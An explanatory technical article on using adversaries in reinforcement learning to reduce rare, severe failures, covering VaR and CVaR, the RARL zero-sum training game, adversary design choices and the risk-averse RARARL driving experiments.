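# Designing adversaries for training against rare, severe failures

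## What is tail risk, and why can a good average hide it?

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which one learner, the adversary, creates difficulties and another, the protagonist, learns to cope with them. Only the protagonist is used after training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated walking and swimming robots while an adversary pushed at their bodies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe that scheme as a dominant one in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*.

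An adversary can be used to reduce tail risk, which is the probability and severity of the rare worst outcomes. The name refers to the thin end of a probability distribution, called its tail. A self-driving car that completes 9,999 trips without trouble and hits a pedestrian on the next has an excellent average despite a serious tail risk. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which usually measures performance by the average.

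### Agents, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, for instance the controller of a simulated car, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. An episode is one complete run of this loop, such as one drive from start to finish. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually with a discount on later rewards:

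$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. Training adjusts the policy based on the rewards the agent has collected.

The same policy can produce different returns from one run to the next because rewards can be random, transitions between states can be random, and the policy may choose its actions partly at random (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021, *ACREL*). A policy therefore has a distribution of returns. Standard reinforcement learning summarizes this distribution by its mean, the expected return, and looks for the policy with the highest one.

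### Two policies

Suppose policy A earns a return of 10 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the other 1%, while policy B always earns 4. A's mean return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so A beats B on average and in 99% of episodes. If the −500 is a trading loss that a small firm can recover over its next few hundred trades, A may well be the right choice. But if it represents a crash, few people would accept it for an extra 0.9 points per episode.

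To express this objection as a number, researchers have borrowed two measures from finance. Both start from a level α, the fraction of episodes that counts as the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return at the edge of that bad end:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\min\{z : P(R\le z)\ge \alpha\}$$

In words, it is the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of episodes finish at or below it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, which one can write as the average of the VaR at every level from 0 up to α:

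$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

For policy A at α = 5%, the worst 5% of episodes are the 1% that end in −500 and another 4% that end in 10. Their average is (0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92. Policy B has no bad outcomes, and all its measures equal 4.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4.9 | 4 |
| Worst return | −500 | 4 |
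| VaR at 5% | 10 | 4 |
| CVaR at 5% | −92 | 4 |

The VaR row looks odd because A is the safer policy by that measure. VaR is the return at the edge of the worst 5% of episodes, and it ignores anything worse. The failure has a probability of only 1%, so the return at that edge is still a good one. If the −500 became −5,000, A's VaR would still be 10, while its CVaR would fall to −992. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, a tutorial on both measures, note that ignoring the size of tail losses has advantages: estimates of VaR are statistically more stable, and CVaR can perform worse when the model of the tail is poor. But it makes VaR unsuitable for anyone worried about the size of a rare disaster.

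Much of the reinforcement-learning literature uses a shorter formula for CVaR, the expected return given that the return is at or below the VaR. This formula is correct when returns vary continuously, a condition that Godbout and colleagues state. It gives the wrong result for policy A, whose VaR is 10. Every return that A can produce is at or below 10, so the formula averages over all the episodes and gives 4.9, the ordinary mean. The full definition avoids this error because it counts only as many of the 10s as are needed to fill the 5%. Sign conventions also differ. Finance usually works with losses, where higher values are worse, so a level of 95% there corresponds to the 5% used here.

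### Average, worst case and bad fraction

The example contains three different aims, and discussions of "robust" or "safe" agents slide easily from one to another.

An agent that maximises its average return ignores how the returns are spread. A large loss counts only in proportion to its probability, so enough small gains can always offset it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a test environment called the Guarded Maze, where the short route to the goal passes through a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes. When the guard is present, the agent loses an average of 32 points. This lowers the short route's average return by only 6.4 points, so it still has the best mean return, although the long route has the best CVaR.

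Maximising the worst possible return ignores probability. By this criterion, policy B is better than policy A whether A ends in −500 once in a hundred episodes or once in a billion, and a policy that earns −499 every time is also better than A. In an open environment, nearly every policy has some conceivable sequence of events that ends in disaster, so the worst case may not separate good policies from bad ones.

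CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case, depending on the level α. At α = 100% it equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Policy B has the higher CVaR at every level below 85%, so the choice of α hardly affects the ranking in this example, though it often will in others. CVaR ignores the better part of the distribution and averages over the rest, so it can still hide a rare, severe failure. If A's failure occurred once in 10,000 episodes instead of once in 100, its CVaR at 5% would rise to about 9, well above B's 4, although the crash would be just as severe. Choosing α = 5% therefore means giving little weight to failures much rarer than that.

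Trained agents can meet a safety target on average and still exceed it by a wide margin in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms designed to keep the average number of safety violations per episode within a limit. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes on navigation tasks full of hazards and averaged the violations in the ten worst episodes, which estimates CVaR at 10%. With the limit set at 25, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) met the target on one task with a mean of 19 violations, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. High performance doesn't explain this result, since the CPO agents earned a return of 2.9 while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

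In that comparison, all nine combinations of algorithm and task had tails that overshot the budget, by 4.4 to 18.2 times. Each tail figure comes from ten episodes per run and, in most cases, three training runs, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but noise can hardly explain excesses this large and consistent. Tetteh and Fleming also found simulated running and hopping tasks on which several methods brought the tail under the budget and kept a high return. A respectable average can therefore occur with either a good tail or a terrible one, and telling which requires examining the tail itself.

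### Chance and ignorance

So far we have treated the odds of policy A as known. An agent in training does not know them, which adds a different kind of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. Each flip improves the estimate of its bias, but the next flip stays just as random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that plays arcade games. The random shape of the next Tetris piece is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the designer's ignorance of which game the agent will face is a source of epistemic uncertainty.

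The risk of −500 under policy A is aleatoric, because even an agent that knew the 1% probability exactly would still incur the loss about once in a hundred episodes and could avoid it only by changing its policy. An agent that has run policy A thirty times and earned 10 each time, which will happen in about three cases out of four, also has an epistemic problem, because it does not know that the −500 exists. Running more episodes would eventually reveal the −500 but would not make it less likely.

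In this literature, "risk" can refer to chance or ignorance, and the two need different measures. CVaR describes chance. Ignorance is commonly measured by how much several estimates of the same return disagree. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) train a set of such estimates on different samples of the data and use the variance among them as their measure of risk. High variance is a reasonable sign that the agent has seldom been in a similar situation, but low variance can be falsely reassuring. If each estimate were a plain average of past returns and none of the samples contained a failure, every estimate for policy A would be 10, and the measured risk would be zero.

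### Why ordinary training learns little from rare failures

In ordinary training, the agent acts, collects returns, and shifts its policy towards whatever has worked better. It learns about failure only from the failures it happens to encounter.

Suppose a learner judges policy A on batches of 50 episodes. About 61% of batches contain no failure and average exactly 10. A batch with one failure averages −0.2, and batches with more failures average even less. No batch of 50 averages 4.9, the true figure. In most batches A appears to beat B by six points, and in the rest it appears to lose by more than four. The learner has to pool many batches to get near the true average, so rare failures mislead even an agent whose only goal is a high average.

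At lower rates, a training run may contain no failures. If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. Measuring such a rate with any confidence takes far more episodes than encountering one failure. The agent also would not learn much from a single failure. It has to find out which of its earlier actions was at fault and what it should have done instead, so it must return to the same dangerous situation and try something else. Those situations are also rare. Each improvement in the policy makes failures rarer still, leaving less evidence about its remaining faults.

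Pan and colleagues argue that varying the training conditions at random, with different road surfaces, loads or weather, guards only against common situations. In their driving simulator, a single risky action may not endanger the car, and a crash can take several bad actions in succession. The car has nine possible actions, so if a crash required one particular sequence of five, choosing at random would produce it on average once in 59,049 attempts. A walking robot that learned on carpet should also manage on ice, but Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way the world may differ from the simulator, and that the space of possible disturbances is too large to sample.

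### The adversary and the zero-sum game

Pinto and colleagues therefore let a second learner search for the disturbances. The adversary observes the same state as the protagonist and takes its own action at each step, for example a push against the robot's foot. When the protagonist receives a reward of $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. This makes the arrangement a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. With $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ for the adversary's, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ for their actions in state $s_t$, the protagonist's objective is

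$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

In the formula, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the return over chance. The minimum picks the adversary's policy that makes this average as low as possible, and the maximum picks the protagonist's policy that does best against such an adversary. Wu and colleagues note that a game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In such a game, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. These guarantees do not extend to neural networks learning continuous movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the adversary has zero strength.

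People often call this training for the worst case because of the minimum, but the phrase is incomplete without saying what the worst case ranges over. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between methods that assume the worst luck in the environment and its own method, which assumes the worst error in the agent's inputs within fixed bounds and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to the paper, policies that prepare for bad luck can still fail on inputs that an algorithm has crafted to fool them. In the zero-sum game, the worst case ranges only over what the adversary can do, and the objective still averages over everything else.

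If the adversary cannot influence policy A's rare crash, A keeps its average of 4.9 and scores higher than B on the max-min objective. But an adversary that can raise the probability of the crash from 1% to 1.2% lowers A's average to 3.88, and B then scores higher. The adversary gives the tail more weight in the average by making failures more frequent. Godbout and colleagues prove that, under suitable limits on the adversary's power, the game has the same solution as maximising CVaR. The protagonist also meets its failures often enough to try out ways of avoiding them, which it does not in ordinary training.

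Pan and colleagues expect an adversary that only minimises total reward to produce catastrophes rarely, so the protagonist may meet few severe failures in training. For example, the adversary might learn to slow the car a little on every lap if that reduces the protagonist's total reward more than an occasional crash would.

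## How is an adversary built, and what sets its strength?

An adversary's design determines whether it slows a car a little on every lap or makes it crash. Designers choose what the adversary can change, what earns it a reward, how much it may do, when it enters training and whether it keeps learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts dozens of methods by choices like these. Designers can combine the choices almost freely, so two methods called adversarial training may have little in common.

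### What the adversary can change

An adversary can interfere with what the agent observes, with what it does or with the state that follows.

An adversary that alters observations does not change the world itself. It might add noise to a car's camera image without moving the pedestrian, so the noise matters only if it changes how the car acts. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a neural network that takes the true state and produces a false one for the agent to act on.

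An adversary can also alter the agent's actions, for instance by turning the wheel three degrees further than the agent chose. This is easy to add to any simulator, but it limits the adversary to what the car's own controls can do.

Other adversaries change the world itself. In an example from the survey by Schott and colleagues, a car has decided to change lanes. The adversary might move the neighbouring vehicles just before the manoeuvre starts, or change their speed during it. It might also move them just afterwards, in which case the car sees the new situation before deciding again. The forces that Pinto and colleagues apply to their robots are also changes to the world, as are changes in transition probabilities, such as the rise from 1% to 1.2% in policy A's risk of a crash.

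Finally, an adversary can act once, before the episode begins, by setting the friction, the robot's mass, the layout of the obstacles or the starting position. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Jia and Choset, 2019) starts its pendulum at a random angle and speed, but an adversary could pick the worst ones. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), changes that last a whole episode often keep the task solvable but can miss weaknesses that appear only when a disturbance comes at the right moment. For example, a slippery floor may never reveal the weakness of a robot that falls only when shoved as its foot lands.

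### What earns the adversary its reward

Most adversaries receive the zero-sum reward, $-r$. This works for any task and doesn't require a theory of how the protagonist might fail, but it gives the adversary the same reward for causing a hundred small losses as for causing one large loss of the same total.

One alternative in the survey rewards the adversary for bringing the system close to a state the designer has picked, such as a car at the edge of the road. This targets a severe failure directly, but only if the designer already knows which one to look for. Other methods reward any change in the agent's decisions, even one that doesn't hurt its performance. When such an adversary acts on the environment, the agent often only switches back and forth between left and right, which has little effect on where it ends up.

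In PAIRED, the adversary designs environments, and its reward is the gap between a third agent's return and the protagonist's. An impossible obstacle course yields no reward because both agents fail, so the adversary has an incentive to find failures that the protagonist could have avoided. Pan and colleagues instead add a bonus for uncertain outcomes, which makes their adversary risk-seeking.

### How much the adversary may do

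An adversary with unlimited force could simply hold a robot to the ground. The usual remedy is a cap on the size of each disturbance, but a designer can also limit the total over an episode. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) does this for disturbances $\delta_t$ over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t}\|\delta_t\|^2\le T\varepsilon$$

With $T$ = 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ = 1, the adversary can push with a force of 1 at every step, or use its whole budget on a single push of about 32. A cap of 1 per step would allow the same steady force but rule out the single large push, so the two limits allow very different accidents.

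An adversary's strength can also be limited by the probability that it acts. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), the adversary takes control with a fixed probability and then performs the worst possible action. If that probability were 10%, drawn independently at each step, the adversary would control any given five steps in a row once in 100,000 attempts on average. A crash that needs five bad actions in a row therefore stays rare in training unless the protagonist takes some of them itself. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates this design to limits on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

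Some designers penalize large disturbances instead of capping them. In semi-competitive RARL, a variant the survey describes, the adversary loses reward for large disturbances, so it uses force only where the damage outweighs the penalty.

Most researchers choose an adversary's strength by trying a range of values and keeping the one that works best. Gu and colleagues adjusted the strength until the protagonist faced a real challenge but could still reach its usual performance. Using one value for the whole task is crude, though. In an example from Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, an agent can recover from a strong disturbance in an open field, but the same disturbance on a narrow bridge may make crossing impossible.

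Their solution ties the adversary's strength to the agent's situation. Let $Q$ be the return that the best possible policy can expect from a given state and action onwards. The adversary must leave a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap between normal conditions and the worst permitted attack:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\kappa\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

If a position is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, and $\kappa$ = 0.6, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. The method has to estimate these values with a neural network, so it meets the condition only approximately.

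Schott and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-legged runner with noise in its observations. They trained the runner for 20 million steps without an adversary and 30 million with one. Agents trained at one constant noise level did well near that level and worse at others. Training at random levels made agents robust to a wider range of noise, and the adaptive version with $\kappa$ = 0.6 produced higher average returns than the random version at every noise level tested, including zero. These results come from one simulated body, and the researchers still had to search for good values of $\kappa$ and the maximum strength.

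### When it enters, and whether it keeps learning

The survey describes the classic procedure as training the agent to competence before introducing the adversary. In RARL, both start from random behaviour. Other methods strengthen the adversary gradually. For example, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) increases the adversary's budget in stages, moving to the next stage only once the agent has made enough progress at the current one.

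An adversary that stops learning takes little compute and keeps training stable, but the protagonist may learn to counter only that adversary's particular behaviour and remain vulnerable to other attacks. As the protagonist learns, it also eventually reaches states that were absent from the adversary's training, where the adversary's behaviour may be pointless.

If the protagonist and adversary both keep learning, each faces a changing opponent. Training becomes erratic when the adversary changes too quickly. When the protagonist trains too long against one version, it can forget how to deal with earlier ones, and failures it had learned to avoid may return. One response is to keep old adversaries and draw from them during training. Gu and colleagues update both learners from the same batch of experience, which they say halves the number of episodes compared with RARL's separate batches.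 According to the survey, such simultaneous updates can make training less stable.

### The root in H-infinity control

RARL takes its game from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, for instance a gust of wind, and let $z_t$ measure how far the machine strays from the desired behaviour, usually together with the control effort. A controller with performance level $\eta$ guarantees, for a machine that starts at rest, that

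$$\sum_t \|z_t\|^2\le \eta^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2$$

for every disturbance, including one with the worst possible timing. A small gust can therefore cause only a small error. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game in which the controller $u$ tries to keep the following sum low and the disturbance tries to raise it:

$$\min_u\max_w\sum_t\left(\|z_t\|^2-\eta^2\|w_t\|^2\right)$$

The second term penalizes disturbances. Lowering $\eta$ reduces this penalty, so the controller must handle a more aggressive adversary. Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic $H_\infty$ control problem with unknown dynamics*, treat a version with random noise as a zero-sum game of the same kind.

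Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the game to agents that learn from experience and called the two players the actor and the disturber. On a linear version of the inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright, the learned policy matched the analytical H-infinity solution. On the full task of swinging the pole up, their controller still worked under changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail. *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) notes that this work offered no theoretical analysis of its learning algorithms.

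Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and capped the adversary's force instead of penalizing it. They argue that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion. An agent that can withstand all such forces should also withstand the errors.

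This argument holds only to the extent that the forces can reproduce the effects of the errors. Pushes on a robot's feet cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso, because the extra weight acts at the torso. Yet Pinto and colleagues trained two of their robots with pushes on the feet alone and then tested them with heavier and lighter torsos. Success in that test would be evidence that robustness extends to disturbances somewhat different from those in training, which the argument alone does not establish.

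RARL also lacks the guarantee of the linear theory. *Model-Free $\mu$ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that even in linear games with quadratic costs, the obvious method of having each player repeatedly take small steps to improve its own result may fail. A double-loop method, which brings one player close to its best reply before the other moves, converges in these games.

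### The RARL training loop

The two players act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. Training goes as follows:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary and run a batch of episodes in which both players act. Use the protagonist's actions and rewards to improve its policy. Repeat this a set number of times with new episodes.
3. Freeze the protagonist and run further batches. Use the adversary's actions and rewards to improve its policy.
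4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

While one player is frozen, the other can treat it as part of the environment, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the updates. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They alternated between the players instead of computing the game's equilibrium at each step, because the computation needed to find the equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of actions. The resulting protagonist has trained most recently against one particular adversary.

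Random pushes would seldom be harmful, and a designer would struggle to write a rule that produces harmful ones. When a cart balancing a pole is moving fast, pushing against its motion helps the protagonist slow the cart and steady the pole, even though this seems like the natural way to cause trouble. The trained adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. Gu and colleagues observed something similar with a swinging pendulum, where their adversary sometimes pushed the same way as the protagonist and carried the pendulum past the top and down the other side.

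With the one-legged hopping robot, the adversary learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground. A fixed adversary could apply the same pattern of forces, but the protagonist would then have only that pattern to learn from, so Pinto and colleagues keep training the adversary.

### Results on five simulated bodies

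The experiments used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The adversary could push only at points that the researchers had chosen:

| Task | Body | Adversary's forces |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a moving cart | Two-dimensional force on the centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | Two-dimensional forces on the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three-link swimmer | Three-dimensional force on the centre of the body |
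| Hopper | One-legged hopper | Two-dimensional force on the foot |
| Walker2d | Two-legged walker | Two-dimensional forces on both feet |

The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, each with a different random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the other random choices in a run. Both methods trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. RARL needs additional episodes to train the adversary, so it uses more simulation than the baseline for the same number of iterations.

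In the test without any disturbance, the average over the trained policies was higher for RARL on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. The comparison of the best policy from each method is less one-sided:

| Task | Baseline, best policy | RARL, best policy | Difference in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
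| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

The figures are mean rewards with one standard deviation. On Swimmer and Hopper, the baseline's best policy scored slightly higher than RARL's, but RARL's policies scored higher on average. Training with the adversary seems to have made good runs more common on these tasks without raising the best result. The paper's claim that RARL outperforms the baseline even when tested without an adversary holds for the average run, but not always for the best policy.

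For the second test, the researchers froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies kept more of their reward than baseline policies did. This test is a fair check on whether the protagonist had merely memorised one opponent. It is a weaker check on how the protagonist handles unfamiliar kinds of disturbances, because the new adversary used the same kind of force as the old one.

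The tests with changed physics go further, because the protagonist had trained with only one value of mass and one of friction. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pole or torso on four tasks, leaving out Swimmer because mass and friction hardly affect it. RARL's average rewards held up better as the mass moved away from its training value. The same was true of friction on the three tasks where it matters, and of most combinations of the two for Hopper and HalfCheetah. These results somewhat support the idea that forces can stand in for errors in the simulator, even when they act on a different part of the body.

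These experiments were all in simulation, but Gu and colleagues tried a related method on a real pendulum, a 271-gram aluminium rod with one motor for the protagonist and another for the adversary. They trained the policy for 1,500 episodes in simulation and about 300 more on the hardware, then attached weights of 20 to 80 grams to the rod. With no added weight, the policy performed about as well as one trained without an adversary. As the weight increased, the policy trained without an adversary soon stopped working, while the adversarially trained one kept a much higher average reward. This result is encouraging, though the pendulum is a very simple machine.

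### Can force stand in for the CVaR level?

Pinto and colleagues set out to maximise CVaR, then replace the level α with the amount of force available to the adversary, on the grounds that a stronger adversary makes RARL optimise for lower percentiles. This makes sense at both ends of the scale, since an adversary with no force leaves training unchanged and one with more force exposes the protagonist to worse episodes. But the paper gives no formula for converting force into a level, and there are reasons to doubt that a general one exists.

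A percentile requires a probability distribution, and RARL doesn't assign probabilities to pushes. Suppose the wind pushes an outdoor robot sideways with a steady force in each episode, and that force follows a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation is 1 newton, the push to the left exceeds 2 newtons in about 2% of episodes. At a windier site with a standard deviation of 2 newtons, the figure is about 16%. A RARL adversary with a cap of 2 newtons would train the same protagonist for both sites, although the cap falls at a different percentile of the wind force at each.

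The cap on force is also only an upper limit on what the adversary can do. An unskilled adversary may cause less damage with a large force than a skilled one causes with a small force, and the same push does less damage once the protagonist has learned to keep its balance. Godbout and colleagues' exact result depends on a limit on how far the adversary can shift probabilities, not on how much force it can apply.

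The CVaR in the formula that Pinto and colleagues start from is also a poor measure of rare crashes. It averages a policy's *expected* return over the worst versions of the physics, such as particular combinations of mass and friction, whereas the CVaR of policy A was an average over its worst episodes. A crash that happens once in a thousand episodes under normal conditions barely changes the expected return, which is calculated before the percentile is applied. Even a perfect conversion from force to this kind of CVaR would therefore not determine the rate of such crashes.

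### What the percentile curves measure

The paper's percentile curves can cause a similar confusion. Pinto and colleagues draw them by sorting the trained policies by final reward and plotting the reward at each percentile. The low end of a curve shows how badly training turns out with an unlucky random seed. RARL's curves are clearly better on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, which is useful to anyone who can do only a few training runs.

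A deployed agent's tail risk depends on how one policy performs over many episodes. Suppose all 50 runs produce policy A from the previous section, which scores −500 in one episode out of a hundred. With enough test episodes, every policy would have nearly the same average, so the percentile curve would be almost flat. It would show excellent reliability across seeds but would not reveal the −500 episodes. Now suppose five of the runs never learn to walk, while the other 45 produce walkers that never fall. The low end of the curve would be very poor, but a developer could discard the five bad policies and safely deploy one of the others.

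The standard deviations in the paper's table of best policies are its closest measure of how much a single policy's results vary, assuming they were calculated over repeated episodes. RARL's are larger than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and smaller only on Swimmer. This does not mean that RARL made the tail worse, because standard deviations also reflect unusually good episodes. Showing that RARL improved the tail would require running each policy for many episodes and counting the severe failures.

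## What happens when a risk-seeking adversary trains a risk-averse agent?

Pan and colleagues developed risk-averse robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARARL), which extends RARL by making both players consider how certain an outcome is. During training, the protagonist avoids actions whose value it is unsure about, while the adversary prefers them. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and counted damage to the car or getting stuck as a catastrophe.

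### Ten estimates of the same value

RARARL builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and estimates the return the agent can expect after each possible action. An ordinary DQN agent picks the action with the highest estimate, $Q(s,a)$. RARARL computes $k=10$ estimates and measures how far they disagree, which is the ensemble variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_i[Q^i(s,a)]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(Q^i(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2$$

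Here $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of the ten. The protagonist $P$ subtracts this variance from an action's value, and the adversary $A$ adds it:

$$\hat{Q}_P(s,a)=Q_P(s,a)-\lambda_P\,\mathrm{Var}_i[Q_P^i(s,a)]$$

$$\hat{Q}_A(s,a)=Q_A(s,a)+\lambda_A\,\mathrm{Var}_i[Q_A^i(s,a)]$$

Both λs are 0.1. Suppose all ten estimates of the value of driving straight on are 4.7, while five of the estimates for steering left are 3 and five are 7. Steering left has the higher average, 5, but its variance is 4, so the protagonist lowers its value to 4.6 and drives straight on. The adversary's estimates are based on its own reward, $-r$, so a high value is bad for the car. Given the same numbers, the adversary would raise the value of steering left to 5.4 and choose that.

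The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the values would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so a λ of 0.1 would make the protagonist far more risk-averse.

The ten estimates come from one network with ten output branches, called heads. Three convolutional layers and one dense layer reduce four consecutive camera frames to 512 numbers, which each head uses to estimate the values of the car's nine actions. The heads differ because each learns from a different random sample of the agent's past experience. Pan and colleagues chose ten heads to get a usable variance estimate while keeping training time tolerable.

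At the start of each training episode, the agent picks one of its ten heads at random and uses that head's values throughout, adjusted by the variance across all ten. In testing, it uses the mean of the heads without the variance adjustment. The rule that updates the heads does not use the variance either. The trained agent therefore has no explicit aversion to risk, and any caution it shows must come from the reward function and the experience it gathered while avoiding uncertain actions.

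### Two drivers in one car

In RARARL, the protagonist and adversary take turns controlling the same car, whereas in RARL they act at the same time. Both choose from the same nine combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. The protagonist drives for ten steps, then the adversary drives for one, and the cycle repeats.

Each player stores only its own experience. When the adversary acts between two of the protagonist's turns, the protagonist's update includes the rewards from the adversary's turn and continues from wherever the adversary left the car.

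Pan and colleagues kept the adversary out of training for the first 550,000 steps because the protagonist could not earn any reward when the adversary was present from the start. The share of the protagonist's actions chosen at random fell from 100% at step 10,000 to 2% at step 500,000, and another 50,000 steps gave its driving time to settle. The adversary enters with no experience of its own. If its random actions follow the same schedule, as the published algorithm suggests, it chooses only 2% of its actions at random from the beginning, so its preference for uncertain actions is an important source of variety.

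The adversary takes only one action in eleven, yet Pan and colleagues describe causing a crash as needing many deliberate steps in one direction. The protagonist has ten steps to correct each nudge, so the adversary must catch the car in a vulnerable position or choose nudges whose effects add up. It could do this at least against a weak opponent. In the paper's example, a trained adversary forced an ordinary DQN driver to the right and into the wall, which random actions at the same rate failed to do.

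The reward function makes a catastrophe expensive compared with ordinary driving. With speed $v$, angle $\theta$ between the car's motion and the road, distance $p$ from the centre line and road width $w$, the reward for one step is

$$r=\begin{cases}0.025\,v\left(\cos\theta-|\sin\theta|-\dfrac{2p}{w}\right) & \text{if the car is neither stuck nor damaged}\\[6pt] -2.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

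A car that follows the centre line at speed 10 earns 0.25 per step, so one catastrophic step cancels ten steps of good driving. At the edge of the road, where $p$ is half $w$, the reward falls to zero even if the car points in the right direction. The agent also can't avoid the penalty by getting stuck somewhere safe.

This asymmetry makes the ensemble variance more sensitive to crashes. If half the heads predict a reward of 0.25 and the rest predict 0, the variance is about 0.016. If half predict −2.5 and the rest predict 0, it is about 1.6, a hundred times as much. With a λ of 0.1, the risk term still lowers the action's value by only about 0.16, while the average of the heads is already −1.25. In this example, the large catastrophe penalty deters the protagonist much more than the risk term does.

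### Results for six ways of training

Pan and colleagues trained six kinds of driver on one track, the Michigan Speedway. They tested each without interference, with one random action for every ten of the driver's own, and with one action by a trained adversary for every ten. The scores below are per episode and cover only the catastrophe part of the reward, so the best possible score is zero.

| Training | No perturbation | Random perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
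|---|---|---|---|
| Single DQN, undisturbed | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads, undisturbed | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk terms for both players (RARARL) | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The driver trained with an adversary but no risk terms is the paper's stand-in for RARL. It uses the same ten-headed network as RARARL, so the comparison is fairer than it would be with Pinto and colleagues' original algorithm.

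Under adversarial perturbation, training with an adversary instead of random actions improves the score from −2.1 to −1.0, while adding the risk term to training with random actions improves it only to −2.0. Combining the two seems to help more than the sum of their separate gains. That sum would give a score of about −0.9, but RARARL, which uses both, scores −0.1.

A plausible reason is that the adversary's risk term offsets a drawback of the protagonist's. A protagonist that avoids uncertain actions learns little about the situations they lead to. The adversary steers the car into those situations, so the protagonist has to practise recovering from them. Random actions would do this less often because they seldom push the car far enough.

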